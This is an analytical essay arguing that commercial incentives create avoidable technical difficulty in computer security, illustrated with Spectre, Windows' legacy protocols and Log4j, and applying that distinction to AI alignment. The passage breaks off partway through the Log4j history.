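# How Commercial Incentives Make Computer Security, and Perhaps AI Alignment, Technically Harder

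## Two explanations of insecurity, and how one can produce the other

Computer security is the work of keeping computers and their data under their owners' control while other people try to take that control away. Engineers have studied it since at least the early 1970s and know a fair amount about how to do it, but companies still ship software with serious flaws, and attackers still find them. The standard technical explanation is that the problem is hard and nobody knows how to solve it at an acceptable cost. The standard economic explanation is that the people who could solve it don't bear the losses when they fail, so they don't try very hard.

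A third view connects the two explanations: commercial incentives shape what companies build, which in turn determines how hard it is to secure. An engineer who says that a system is too complicated to defend may be right, but the complexity may still be there because it once helped sell the product. *Produced difficulty* is the part of a technical problem's difficulty that exists because builders chose one design over an available alternative that served the same purpose. *Intrinsic difficulty* is the part that any builder would face in providing the same function with the knowledge of the time. Artificial intelligence companies that build for capability first, and work afterwards on alignment (making a system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend), may likewise be making alignment harder than it had to be.

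### The difficulty explanation

The best general statement of the technical explanation is in *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986), an essay mostly about why software projects run late. Brooks argued that programs are more complex for their size than perhaps anything else people make, because no two parts are alike. When a programmer notices two similar parts, she merges them into one. A program therefore grows by adding different parts, and since the parts interact, its complexity grows faster than its size. Nobody can list all the states such a program can get into, and Brooks located "security trapdoors" among the states that nobody had pictured.

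Attackers make this worse. A bug that ordinary users would hit once in a century does little harm until an attacker searches for it and triggers it on purpose. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven security specialists on the dominance of Microsoft, noted that the defender has to counter every possible attack, while the attacker needs only one that works.

Spectre, an attack that researchers announced in early 2018, is very strong evidence for this explanation. When a modern processor reaches a fork in a program, it guesses which way to go, runs ahead along that path, and discards the work if the guess turns out wrong. Before Spectre, according to *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020), people saw no security problem in wrong guesses because the processor cancels them. But the cancelled work leaves traces in parts of the processor that different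 programs share, and an attacker can recover secrets from those traces by timing later operations. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) says this gives the attacker read access to all addressable memory, including data that no program is currently using. Intel, ARM, AMD, MIPS, IBM and Oracle all reported affected products.

The case is strong because the people who missed the flaw were skilled and had good reason to care. Cryptographers already knew that attackers could learn secrets from a processor's cache (its small, fast memory), and they had written defences. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) explains that those defences covered only the instructions that a program officially executes, not the ones the processor runs on a guess. More investment in research might have found the flaw sooner, but it's hard to see how a better liability rule would have made anyone repair something that nobody had thought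 of.

### The incentive explanation

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, made the opposing case in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), arguing that insecurity is "at least as much" due to perverse incentives as to a lack of technical measures. His first example was fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security.

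Banks on both sides of the Atlantic faced broadly the same technical problem, so difficulty alone can't easily explain the gap. But the comparison covers only a handful of countries, and the diagnosis is an inference. In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) recalled that the spending figures had puzzled him until the economist Hal Varian suggested that protection from liability had made British banks lazy. Anderson and Moore's 2008 survey, *Information Security Economics*, says only that this "may have been" what happened.

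The banking story illustrates an externality, which is a cost of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. In an example Anderson borrowed from Varian, a computer owner might happily pay $100 for software that protects her own machine, but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon or Microsoft. Each owner's choice is sensible, but because they all reason this way, attackers end up with a large supply of hijacked machines. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, compared the result to air pollution and traffic congestion.

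Buyers who do want security run into a different obstacle, which economists call the market for lemons. George Akerlof made the argument, and Anderson illustrated it with a town that has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the lemons, worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which cars are good, but buyers don't. Buyers who expect an even chance of getting a good car will offer the average value, $2,000. At that price nobody with a good car will sell, so only lemons come to market. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000 and no good cars are sold, even though some people would have paid $3,000 for a car they could trust.

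Software buyers are in much the same position when a vendor tells them that its product is secure. In some cases they are worse off, because the vendor doesn't know either, as Anderson and Moore point out. Akerlof's model doesn't strictly apply in those cases, because it assumes that sellers know more than buyers. If everyone is equally ignorant, good and bad products can both sell at the same price. But the effect on investment is similar, because nobody earns more by making a good product.

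Independent inspection looks like the obvious remedy, and governments tried it. Under the American "Orange Book" scheme the government evaluated products that it meant to rely on itself. Under the later Common Criteria the vendor pays a commercial laboratory, and so has a motive to shop around for the laboratory that asks the fewest questions. Anderson had worked on half a dozen or so disputed evaluations under the later scheme and found the approach satisfactory in none of them. (The older scheme had its own trouble: its evaluators were cautious and slow, and the products they approved were often out of date.)

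The last piece is first-mover advantage. Many information products become more valuable to each user as more people use them. The first copy may cost millions to produce, while each further copy costs almost nothing. Customers who have built their work around a product face lock-in, meaning that switching costs them more than staying, even if the alternative is better. Markets with these features tend to end with one dominant firm, and a company that arrives late with a safer product may find no customers left to win. It is therefore rational to ship early and fix problems by the third version. Anderson used this to explain the weak security of Windows in the 1990s without supposing that Microsoft's engineers were careless.

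In its strongest form, the claim is that vendors could write much safer software with the tools they already have, but the market gives them little reason to. Anderson and Moore supported it with an analogy to large software projects. Perhaps 30% of these fail, and that rate hasn't changed despite better tools and training. They took this as a sign that technical risk isn't the underlying problem. But they also remarked that the failed projects are bigger now than in the 1970s, which fits the difficulty explanation just as well, because better tools let people attempt harder projects until they again reach the limit of what they can manage.

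Spectre, or at least part of its history, is hard to explain by incentives too. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* concludes that it is rational for processor makers not to fix the flaw, at the expense of security as a whole. That may well explain why the flaw persisted after 2018, but not why designers failed to see it before then.

### From a market choice to an engineering problem

People who hold either explanation tend to treat the engineering problem as fixed and argue over how hard it is or who will pay to solve it. A two-step model drops that assumption.

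In the first step, a builder picks a design x, which brings in revenue R(x) and exposes everyone who depends on it to expected losses L(x). The builder bears only a fraction k of those losses, so it picks the x that maximizes R(x) − kL(x). When k is small, this is close to picking the design with the most revenue.

In the second step, perhaps years later, somebody asks an engineer to bring the system up to a security level s. The cost, C(s, x), depends on both the target s and the design x. The engineer takes x as given, so the difficulty looks purely technical to her, and her estimate of it may be exactly right. But market incentives determined x, and a different design would have given her a different technical problem.

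To illustrate these steps with invented numbers, suppose a builder is choosing between two designs that do the same job. Design A would earn 100, while design B would take longer to bring to market and earn 90. Expected losses are 40 under A and 10 under B, and the builder bears a quarter of them. A is then worth 100 − 10 = 90 to the builder and B is worth 90 − 2.5 = 87.5, so the builder picks A. If it bore all the losses, it would compare 60 with 80 and pick B. Years later, a new law makes the builder liable for all losses. Securing A well enough to prevent them costs 30. Securing B would have cost only 8, but switching to B now would cost 50, so the builder pays 30 to secure A. The law corrects the builder's incentives, but its engineers still face a problem that costs 22 more to solve than it would have under B. That 22 is produced difficulty, and the remaining 8 is intrinsic.

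So a reform that corrects k restores the effort but does not by itself undo the earlier choice of design. The design changes only if the saving in C exceeds the cost of switching, which tends to rise as customers build on the product. Backward compatibility, the promise that software written for an old version will still work with the new one, raises that cost further.

Parts of this argument appear in the early literature. Engineers have long known that a system is easier to defend if its trusted core, the part that must be correct for the whole to be secure, is small enough that people can hope to find its bugs. Anderson doubted in 2001 that such a core would arrive soon, because it would make applications harder to write and the platform therefore less attractive to developers. Here, as in the model, a commercial incentive determines the design, which in turn determines whether finding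 the bugs is feasible.

Geer and colleagues were more explicit. They argued that Microsoft's tight integration of its applications with its operating system drove both the company's dominance and the insecurity of its products, that rival systems worked without such integration, and that cleaner designs had existed since the 1960s. Their report was published by a trade association whose members included AOL, Sun Microsystems and Oracle, all competitors of Microsoft, according to a 2003 mailing-list post on the *CCIA Microsoft report*. The association said that Geer and colleagues had reached their conclusions independently, but the claim about motive still needs separate evidence. *Spectre Attacks* ends with a similar point about processors, and no competitor appears to be involved. It attributes the flaws to the technology industry's long focus on performance, which added layers of complex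 optimisation.

Brooks made a distinction that resembles the one between intrinsic and produced difficulty. He divided the difficulties of software into essential ones, which are inherent in it, and accidental ones, which accompanied its production at the time but were not inherent. Having to write raw machine instructions was an accidental difficulty. High-level programming languages removed much of it, and most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Brooks thought most of the remaining difficulty was essential.

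The two distinctions don't match. Before anyone had invented a compiler, programmers had no alternative to writing machine instructions, so their difficulty was accidental in Brooks's sense but intrinsic given the knowledge of the time. A difficulty can also be essential to one project but produced by the market around it, and this case matters more here. Brooks counted conformity among the essential difficulties because a program has to fit interfaces that other people designed, often for no good reason, and redesigning the program alone can't remove the resulting complexity. The team that writes the program can't change the interface, just as the engineer in the second step can't change x. But somebody in the industry chose that interface, possibly for money, and could have chosen another.

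Some economists doubt that markets often make avoidable mistakes of this sort. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) accepted that early choices constrain later ones and asked when this amounts to an error. In what they called second-degree path dependence, the chosen path turns out worse than another, but nobody could have known it at the time. They found this regrettable but not inefficient. In third-degree path dependence, a better option was known and feasible, and people failed to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis thought this form hard to establish, for theoretical reasons as well as for lack of evidence. They reasoned that people who face all the consequences of an early choice have a reason to choose well. If they don't face them all, the prospect of a loss gives somebody a reason to arrange something better. If that arrangement would cost more than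 it saved, the alternative was not better after all.

The first of those replies is weak in computer security, because builders don't face all the consequences of insecurity. The last is stronger, because coordinating millions of users and thousands of software firms is expensive. But produced difficulty is a more modest claim than third-degree path dependence. It requires that an alternative design existed, but leaves open whether the world would have been better off with it. For example, buyers may have been better off with fast processors vulnerable to Spectre than with slower, safer ones.

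Railway history gives some support to a middle position. *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (Klein, 2010) quotes a review of Doug Puffert's book on how railways settled on their track gauges. Puffert found that the participants lacked perfect foresight but understood that early adoption encourages further adoption, and tried to use this to lock in the gauge they preferred.

### Why percentage shares mislead

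When two causes multiply each other's effects, there may be no way to say how much of the problem each one accounts for, even though the phrase "at least as much" seems to imply that there is.

In an invented example, the number of flaws in a product equals its code size times the flaws per unit of code. Over some years, commercial incentives push the code size from 1 to 5, while purely technical causes raise the flaws per unit from 100 to 300. The number of flaws rises from 1 × 100 = 100 to 5 × 300 = 1,500, an increase of 1,400. We can find the share due to incentives by changing one factor at a time and seeing how much the total changes.

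| Which factor changes first | Increase assigned to incentives (size) | Increase assigned to technical causes (density) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 400 | 1,000 |
| Density | 1,200 | 200 |

Incentives account for 29% of the increase in one calculation and 86% in the other, though both use the same facts and correct arithmetic. Growth in size alone would have added 400 flaws, and growth in density alone 200. The remaining 800 are the extra flaws in the extra code, which exist only because both size and density grew. Only the order of subtraction determines which cause they are attributed to.

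Averaging the two orders gives incentives 800 and technical causes 600. This splits the joint 800 equally, which is a convention, since nothing about software or markets makes half the correct portion. Dividing the joint part in proportion to what each cause did alone would be just as reasonable, and it raises the share of incentives from 57% to 67%. A third method uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so the order stops mattering. It gives incentives 59%, but that is a share of proportional growth, not of flaws, and the method works only if the two factors multiply exactly. They would not if larger programs also had more flaws per unit, as Brooks's account of complexity would lead one to expect.

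Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, made the general point about genes and environment. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to decide who contributed more by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin allowed one exception, for causes whose effects add up, so that each makes the same difference whatever the other is doing, but the effects of code size and flaw density don't combine that way.

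He also separated this problem from an easily confused one, deciding which of two alternative causes explains a given case. Anderson and Moore's later wording, that bad incentives cause security failures "at least as often" as bad design, suggests a count of cases, each with a single cause. Such a count makes sense only if no failure has both causes, but a failure does have both if incentives produced the bad design.

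Comparison across many cases may work somewhat better. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) treats it as widely accepted that one can't give either of two entangled causes particular credit in a single case, but allows that one of them may be responsible for more of the variation across a population. Lewontin's warning still applies, because the answer depends on which population one studies. Among companies that all write huge programs, for example, program size will seem to explain very little of the variation in security.

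Even if we knew the correct share, we wouldn't know what to do. Lewontin noted that a trait can be wholly heritable in some population and still change completely after a simple change of environment. In the invented example, returning the size to 1 would remove 1,200 flaws and leave 300, while returning the density to 100 would remove 1,000 and leave 500. The two reductions add up to more than the whole increase, so they can't be shares of it. But they are more useful than shares to someone with a limited budget, because they show what each remedy would achieve.

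### Three tests for produced difficulty

Asking what a different choice would have changed is more promising than asking for a percentage. Three tests make the question specific enough to check against a historical record.

1. Did builders at the time know of an alternative with the same function?
2. Do the payoffs explain why they passed it over?
3. Does the difficulty fall when somebody changes the choice?

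Like Liebowitz and Margolis's distinction between second- and third-degree path dependence, the known-alternative test excludes alternatives that were recognized as better only in hindsight. The test also requires deciding what counts as "the same function", and that decision can matter a lot. A system that is safer because it does less fails the test, unless its users didn't need what it leaves out.

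The payoff test can mislead because one can nearly always find a financial explanation for a design choice afterwards. That explanation is more credible if records from the time show builders weighing revenue, speed to market or the convenience of developers against a safer design. It is less credible if builders with nothing to sell made the same choice, since habit or ignorance would then explain it as well.

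The reversal test is the most informative of the three because it relies on the effect of an actual change rather than a story about causes. Difficulty may fall because everyone's tools improved in the meantime, so a fair test compares the changed system with similar systems that kept the old design. Difficulty may also move elsewhere, for example from the vendor to the people who write applications. A late change may help less than an early one would have, because by then other products depend on the old design.

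Spectre gives a mixed result. Processors that don't run ahead on guesses were known to be possible, but they were slower, and speed was a large part of what buyers were paying for, so it is debatable whether they provided "the same function". No one knew at the time that guessing carried this particular danger. The payoff test gives a clearer result, since performance sold processors, and turning off the guessing would remove much of the speed along with the attack. On balance, the difficulty looks mostly intrinsic up to 2018, and increasingly a matter of choice in designs begun after that.

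### Three readings of the claim about AI

Capability-first development means choosing designs and training methods for what the system can do, and working on its alignment afterwards. The claim that this makes alignment harder can mean three things. We can distinguish them by treating the difficulty of aligning a system to a fixed standard as a function of the date, the system's design, and its capability.

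On the *order* reading, capability arrives before alignment methods are ready. Companies in a race reach a given level of capability while systems at that level are still hard to align, though the same system would be easier to align a few years later, once researchers have learned more. On the *form* reading, the designs that companies chose are harder to align than other designs that could have been equally capable at the same date. This reading most closely matches the two-step model, with x as the architecture or the training method. On the *level* reading, more capable systems are harder to align regardless of how or when they are built.

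Only order and form are produced difficulty in the sense defined above. For form, builders passed over another design, and for order, they passed over a plan that would have done the alignment work earlier or reached the capability later. Order counts only if the alignment work could have been done earlier. Some methods may be impossible to develop until there are capable systems to try them on, and to that extent nobody chose the sequence. The level reading fails the known-alternative test because it denies that there is any easier way to provide the same capability. Commercial pressure may still explain why companies want so much capability so soon, but wanting a capability is different from choosing a needlessly difficult way to provide it.

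Each reading would also need different evidence. Comparing two systems of the same date and equal capability, but built in different ways, would provide evidence about form. A system that became easier to align while its capability stayed fixed would provide evidence about order. If difficulty rose with capability in every design tried, that would favour level. Such comparisons are scarce because a new system usually differs from its predecessor in date, training method and capability together. Dividing its alignment problems into percentages for order, form and level would meet the same difficulty as dividing the 1,400 flaws.

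## Windows: serving developers and keeping old software running

In the 1990s Microsoft had to please both computer buyers and software companies. Buyers wanted the system with the most programs, and software companies wanted the system with the most buyers. Anderson traced the weak security of Windows to Microsoft's need to please the software companies.

### Why the controls were weak

His account starts with the contest between the PC and the Mac. Once software companies expected the PC to outsell the Mac, they wrote their products for the PC first and for the Mac later, if at all. They also found the PC easier to work with. More programs attracted more buyers, which attracted more programs, and the Mac lost most of its markets. In such a contest, a platform owner has reason to court developers even more than users.

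Strict security makes it harder to write software for a platform. Under mandatory security, the operating system gives each program access only to the files and functions it needs, whether or not the developer agrees. The developer has to work out what her program needs, handle refused requests, and deal with customers whose favourite feature has stopped working. She gets little in return, because a break-in mostly hurts the customer. Anderson concluded that mandatory security would reduce the platform's value. In "System Evaluation and Assurance", a chapter of his 2001 textbook, he added that a platform owner who forced developers to use its access controls would risk driving them to a competitor.

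Microsoft's Windows releases fit this account. Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications either ran with administrator privilege or needed dangerously powerful system services, so the controls often made no difference.

This is also how convenience for developers enlarges the trusted core. If a card game runs with administrator privilege, a bug in it can give an attacker the whole machine, so the game must be correct too. The real core is then the operating system plus every privileged program the owner has installed, including many that Microsoft didn't write. Anderson doubted that a small core would arrive soon because of developers' convenience.

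Anderson was reasoning from outside Microsoft, and his textbook also reports that insiders blamed many of the problems on the tens of thousands of people the company had hired in the late 1990s, many of whom cared more about stock options than about good code. That could explain careless programming, but it doesn't explain well why applications routinely bypassed access controls that worked.

A 2002 memo to employees from Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, is better evidence of motive. In the memo, which IT World Canada quoted, he wrote that the company had made its products more compelling by adding features and "by making our platform richly extensible". This confirms that Microsoft saw features and extensibility as selling points, though it doesn't show that anyone there had considered a safer design and rejected it.

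### How the size of the core changes the odds

Anderson used a rough calculation to show why a large system favours the attacker. He assumed that Windows 2000, with its 35 million lines of code, contains a million bugs, and that a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any particular one. The attacker has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. The defender has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together are worth 10 million hours of testing a year.

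In one year the attacker can expect to find 1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 bug. The defender does ten thousand times as much testing and finds about 10,000 of the million bugs, so the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only about 1%. Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10% for the defender. Both figures are ten times too high for these inputs, and correcting them strengthens his point. He also wrote that the defender would find the attacker's bug after ten years, but the chance of that is still only about 10%.

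He considered what might help the defender. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, the attacker needs about 100 helpers, which is still far less effort than the defender makes. If half of the critical bugs are stack overflows, in which a program writes more data than the space reserved for it can hold, a new compiler might remove them all at once. That would halve the number of bugs the attacker finds, but the defender's chance of having found any given remaining bug would still be 1%.

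A smaller core helps much more. If the core is a thousandth of the size and has 1,000 bugs, both sides concentrate their testing on a thousandth of the code, so a particular bug takes 1,000,000 hours to find on average. The attacker still finds 1,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 1 bug a year. But the defender now spends ten times the average time needed to find a particular bug, so his chance of having found the attacker's bug is 1 − e^(−10), or over 99.99%.

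| | Large core | Core a thousandth the size |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Average hours to find a particular bug | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Bugs the attacker finds in a year | about 1 | about 1 |
| Bugs the defender finds in a year | about 10,000 | almost all 1,000 |
| Chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug | about 1% | over 99.99% |

The attacker's yield stays the same because there are fewer bugs but each is easier to find, and the two effects cancel. The defender gains because he needs to find every bug, while the attacker needs only one. The defender now finds any given bug in about five weeks on average, and has roughly a 96% chance of finding them all by the end of the year. Neither side has become more skilled or spent more money. In the two-step model, this is the effect of the design x on the cost C(s, x).

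The result holds only if the number of bugs is proportional to the amount of code and the small core contains everything an attacker could usefully attack. The second condition often fails. If the secret is in a document, an attacker may be able to get it through the word processor without touching the core.

The model also assumes that bugs are independent and equally hard to find, and that people find them at random and fix them immediately. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* discusses how such assumptions fail. Bugs aren't always independent. For example, after researchers published the first attacks on the cryptographic processors that protect cash-machine PINs, many more soon followed. Testers paid by the vendor are also often much worse at finding flaws than people who really want to break in.

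Bugs also vary a lot in how hard they are to find, and the hard ones persist. Studies of large systems, beginning with IBM's mainframes, found that the chance of failure on the next test falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the amount of testing done so far, rather than exponentially, as it would with a single bug. Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* looked at vulnerability records for Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, an operating system from Sun, and found a much slower decline than an earlier study had. A mixture of easy and hard bugs tends to move both of the table's percentages towards the middle, because attacker and defender both find the easy ones first. The small core still comes out well ahead, but the 99.99% is not a precise estimate.

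The assumption about immediate fixes is probably the least realistic. According to Anderson, IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Customers may also be rational to delay installing an update, since it could break a critical system. Anderson noted that most network attacks at the time used flaws that already had patches.

### Old protocols that stayed switched on

It is also hard to remove anything from a platform once applications depend on it. Windows's old network protocols are a good example, because Microsoft had better replacements and said publicly that it wanted the old versions gone.

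Windows machines share files and printers using a protocol called SMB. In *Stop using SMB1*, Pyle (2016), the Microsoft manager responsible for the protocol, wrote that version 1 was nearly 30 years old and "designed for a world that no longer exists", one without malicious actors. Later versions added protections, but if a network still allowed version 1, an attacker between a user's machine and a file server could block the newer versions and answer in the server's name. The user's machine would treat it as an old server and fall back to SMB1, losing the protections unless the administrator had required encryption for that shared folder. Pyle said that Microsoft had seen this happen.

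An old protocol also keeps old code running, which can have bugs of its own. In 2017 WannaCry, ransomware (malicious software that locks files and demands payment), spread between computers through a flaw in Microsoft's SMB1 code. A patch could close that flaw, but RunAs Radio's *Turn Off SMB1 with Ned Pyle* said the best patch was to remove the protocol. Windows itself hadn't depended on SMB1 since 2006. Microsoft put it on a list of features for possible removal in June 2013, eWeek reported, and stopped installing it by default in most cases only in the autumn of 2017. Most Windows users had therefore been exposed to this risk for about eleven years without needing the protocol.

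Version 1 was only part of the danger. Cisco's *SMB and the return of the worm* describes malware such as SamSam and Bad Rabbit, which got into a network by other means and then used SMB to move around inside it. Part of the difficulty is intrinsic, because any convenient way of sharing files between machines will help an intruder somewhat, whoever designs it.

In 2026 Microsoft is removing two old methods by which users prove their identity to other machines on a network, and it has got further with one than the other. The modern Windows method is Kerberos, in which a central server called a domain controller issues an encrypted ticket for each service the user wants to reach. If the server encrypts the ticket with RC4, a weak old cipher, an attacker who obtains the ticket can guess at the service's password offline without anyone noticing.

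Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* (2026) describes the stages of RC4's removal. An update in January added warnings about services that still relied on RC4. In April the default changed to AES, a stronger cipher, but administrators could still reverse the change. The July update removed the rollback option, and Microsoft's *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins* (2026) confirmed on 14 July that the last stage had begun. However, administrators can still allow RC4 explicitly, even for a whole network. A domain controller with that setting logs a warning, which Microsoft describes as notice of "insecure behavior that we will not be changing".

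NTLM, the other method, is more than three decades old, and Windows mostly uses it when Kerberos is unavailable. It doesn't verify the server's identity, and an attacker can relay a user's login to another machine. According to *Advancing Windows security* (Gewida, 2026), Microsoft deprecated NTLM in June 2024, which meant it would still work but get no further improvements. Microsoft has since announced a plan to go further. Tools to find remaining uses of NTLM were already available in January 2026, and Microsoft scheduled replacements for its most common uses for the second half of the year. The next major release of Windows Server and the accompanying Windows versions will block NTLM over the network by default, though customers will be able to switch it back on.

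### How one device can hold up a network

In June 2017 Microsoft (2017) began listing products that still needed SMB1. The list, much of it from customers' reports, eventually included office printers from Canon and Xerox, home routers from Linksys and Belkin, Siemens control panels for industrial machinery, dental software, Sonos speakers and the Nintendo 3DS. One health program required customers to turn off the newer versions of SMB.

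An office might have 1,000 modern PCs and one old scanner that saves its scans to a shared folder. The scanner works only with SMB1, so the file server has to accept SMB1. Unless the administrator isolates the server, it will also accept SMB1 from an intruder. If everyone also reads files from an old storage box that supports only SMB1, all 1,000 PCs have to keep SMB1 too, and an attacker can force any of them to fall back to it. The manufacturer that never updated the scanner bears none of this risk.

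The larger a network is, the more likely it is to include a device that needs an old protocol. Suppose one device in a thousand needs it, and these devices are scattered at random. An office with 20 devices has a 98% chance of having none that need it, while a company with 5,000 devices has less than a 1% chance. The companies with the most machines to protect, which are presumably also valuable customers, will usually be the last that can agree to the protocol's removal.

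Microsoft's guidance on RC4 shows how an exception made for one device can weaken a whole network. Some non-Windows devices log in using a stored file of keys, and those with only RC4 keys may stop working when the default changes to AES. Microsoft first recommends getting the vendor to fix the device. If the vendor won't, the administrator can allow RC4 for just the device's account. As a last resort, she can allow it by default across the network, which leaves every account vulnerable.

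The narrow exception is better because it keeps a single device from weakening the whole network. But to use it, the administrator has to know that the device exists and which account it uses. She can't rely on the warnings, because Microsoft cautions that their absence doesn't guarantee that every non-Windows device will keep working. If she tightens the setting, something may soon break and people will blame her, whereas an attack may never come if she leaves it alone.

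### What removal costs

Compatibility is worth a lot to the people who use it, so not all of this is negligence. A factory that bought a control panel to run a machine is still getting what it paid for if the panel runs the machine ten years later. When Microsoft removed SMB1, it also removed the old way of browsing for other computers on a home or office network, which depended on SMB1. One user complained on Microsoft's blog that sharing files that way had been trivially easy, while the recommended method was tedious and error-prone on more than a few computers. Pyle's post described a newer way to find computers, but some older devices don't support it.

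Compatibility therefore complicates the known-alternative test. A version of Windows that can't use SMB1 does not serve the same purpose for the owner of an old scanner. But Microsoft could have taken the less drastic step of leaving SMB1 uninstalled by default and letting the people who needed it add it. It made the protocol easy to remove in Windows 8.1 and took it out of the default installation four years later. The risk in those four years looks like mostly produced difficulty for the majority who never used SMB1, but much less so for the minority who did.

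Removal also became easier once people expected it to happen. Microsoft's list records a series of vendors that fixed their products after June 2017. TP-Link published new software for one of its routers in January 2018, and Canon's technicians were installing an update for some printers by that June. Some of these vendors might have done the work anyway. But Pyle had been telling customers to use their buying power against slow vendors, and for many products the fix was a software update. At least part of the seemingly unavoidable difficulty of switching came from a lack of pressure on vendors to do modest work.

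### The 2002 memo

Gates's memo to all Microsoft employees on 15 January 2002, called "Trustworthy computing", comes close to an experiment on the role of priorities. Faced with a choice between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security". No new law had made Microsoft liable for its customers' losses, but Gates argued that features would be worthless if customers didn't trust the software.

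The company's behaviour changed quickly. Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) includes the recollections of Michael Howard, a security specialist who had briefed Gates on software vulnerabilities for two hours the month before. It also describes the Security Development Lifecycle, which built security checks into software development. USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a conference slide that cites the *New York Times*, describes 7,000 programmers stopping development for February 2002 to take special security training. Ten years later, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing*, security experts inside and outside the company agreed that Windows had become harder to compromise.

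This is fairly good evidence that neglect had been part of the problem, but it is a weak reversal test because it lacks a good comparison with systems whose makers had not changed course. The closest comparison is Anderson's remark, a few years after the memo, that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Without a matching figure from before 2002, that can't show whether Windows had improved relative to Linux. Also, training programmers changes how they write code but leaves the basic design much as it was. *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) reports a similar complaint about Microsoft's earlier record from Dan Kusnetzky, an analyst at the research firm IDC. He said Microsoft had patched individual programs "rather than reconsidering the basic architecture" that left them open to attack.

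Anderson's theory suggests a less flattering reading of the memo. In the 2008 edition of *System Evaluation and Assurance*, he wrote that companies racing to dominate a platform ship too little security, and that once they have won, they add the wrong kind, designed to lock customers in. Microsoft had won the PC market by 2002, so the timing fits. The removal of SMB1 fits less well. It didn't tie customers more closely to Microsoft, because Apple's computers and Samba, a free program for sharing files with Windows, already supported the newer versions of SMB.

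Even after Microsoft changed its priorities, its earlier commitments kept old protocols in use. SMB1 remained in the default installation for more than fifteen years after the memo, and RC4 remained a default for Kerberos tickets for twenty-four. Customers' old equipment explains only part of the delay, because Microsoft's own code also depended on old protocols. Windows fell back to NTLM whenever someone logged in with an account that existed only on one machine, because Kerberos required a domain controller. Some core Windows components also had NTLM written directly into them. In January 2026, Microsoft was still working on replacements for both dependencies.

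## Log4j: a feature its maintainers disliked but kept

Microsoft kept its old protocols running for paying customers. The volunteers who maintain Log4j give their software away, but they also kept a dangerous feature because somebody might depend on it. In December 2021 the public learned that an attacker could use the feature to take over a computer just by getting it to record a line of text. Security researchers called the flaw Log4Shell.

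Log4j is a logging library, which is code that programmers add to their programs to record what those programs do, such as who logged in or which request failed. *The long history of log4j* (Grobmeier, 2025), written by one of the maintainers, explains that without such records developers couldn't see what their programs were doing. A logging library is normally expected to accept text and store it reliably. Log4j also interpreted the text and acted on it, which arguably no logging system should do, according to *Lessons from Log4j* (Corbet, 2021).

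### How a log line came to fetch code

On 17 July 2013, Woonsan Ko (2013), in *Lookup support for JNDI resources?*, asked the Log4j mailing list for help creating a separate log file for each of his web applications. He wanted Log4j to use JNDI, the Java Naming and Directory Interface, to work out which application a message came from, so that he wouldn't have to add code to his applications. JNDI is a standard part of Java that lets a program fetch something by name from a directory, possibly on another machine. Ralph Goers, who had revived the project by starting version 2, replied the same day that this "should be easy to do" and invited Ko to send the code.

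Ko did, and the team added it to Log4j on 18 July, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the official American inquiry. Grobmeier recalled that the team accepted it without hesitation. JNDI was a core part of Java, version 2 was still in beta, and few people noticed the change.

In his formal request, *JNDI Lookup plugin support*, Ko asked for JNDI lookups "in the configuration", meaning the settings file that a system's owner writes. Lookups are fairly safe there because outsiders can't normally edit the file. The danger came from how Log4j built each log line. In the 2025 talk *What if Log4Shell were to happen today?*, Karwasz, the project's chair, described the two features involved. One was the lookup, a placeholder that Log4j replaces with a value, such as the current user's name. The other was the pattern, a template for each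 line that might include the date, then the user's name, then the message.

The safe order is to fill in the owner's placeholders first and then insert the message as plain text. Log4j inserted the message first and then searched the whole line for placeholders, so it also carried out any in the message. An office would have the same problem if it typed a customer's name into a form letter and then ran the mail merge again, because a customer could give a merge instruction as his name.

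Log messages often include text from strangers, such as a username or a search term. Because JNDI was among the available lookups, a stranger could submit a placeholder that made Log4j contact a server of his choosing and run code from it. The attack required no password and no mistake by a user, and the flaw received the highest possible severity score, 10.0. Each feature was reasonable by itself, but their combination illustrates Brooks's point that a program's parts interact in ways nobody has pictured.

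### Seven years of off switches

In November 2014, a user raised the order of evaluation with the team as a nuisance rather than a security problem. In Apache's *Ability to disable (date) lookup completely*, a ticket on the project's public request list, the user complained that Log4j was altering messages from Apache Camel, another library with similar-looking placeholders. The user asked for a switch to disable lookups and thought they should probably be off by default.

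Karwasz said that the team classified the behaviour as a feature and added an option to disable it. The option arrived in version 2.7, but lookups in messages stayed on for anyone who didn't know about it. Kozak later asked, in *Add property to disable message pattern converter lookups*, for one setting that would disable them everywhere, instead of an option in every pattern. Version 2.10.0 added that setting, but lookups still stayed on by default.

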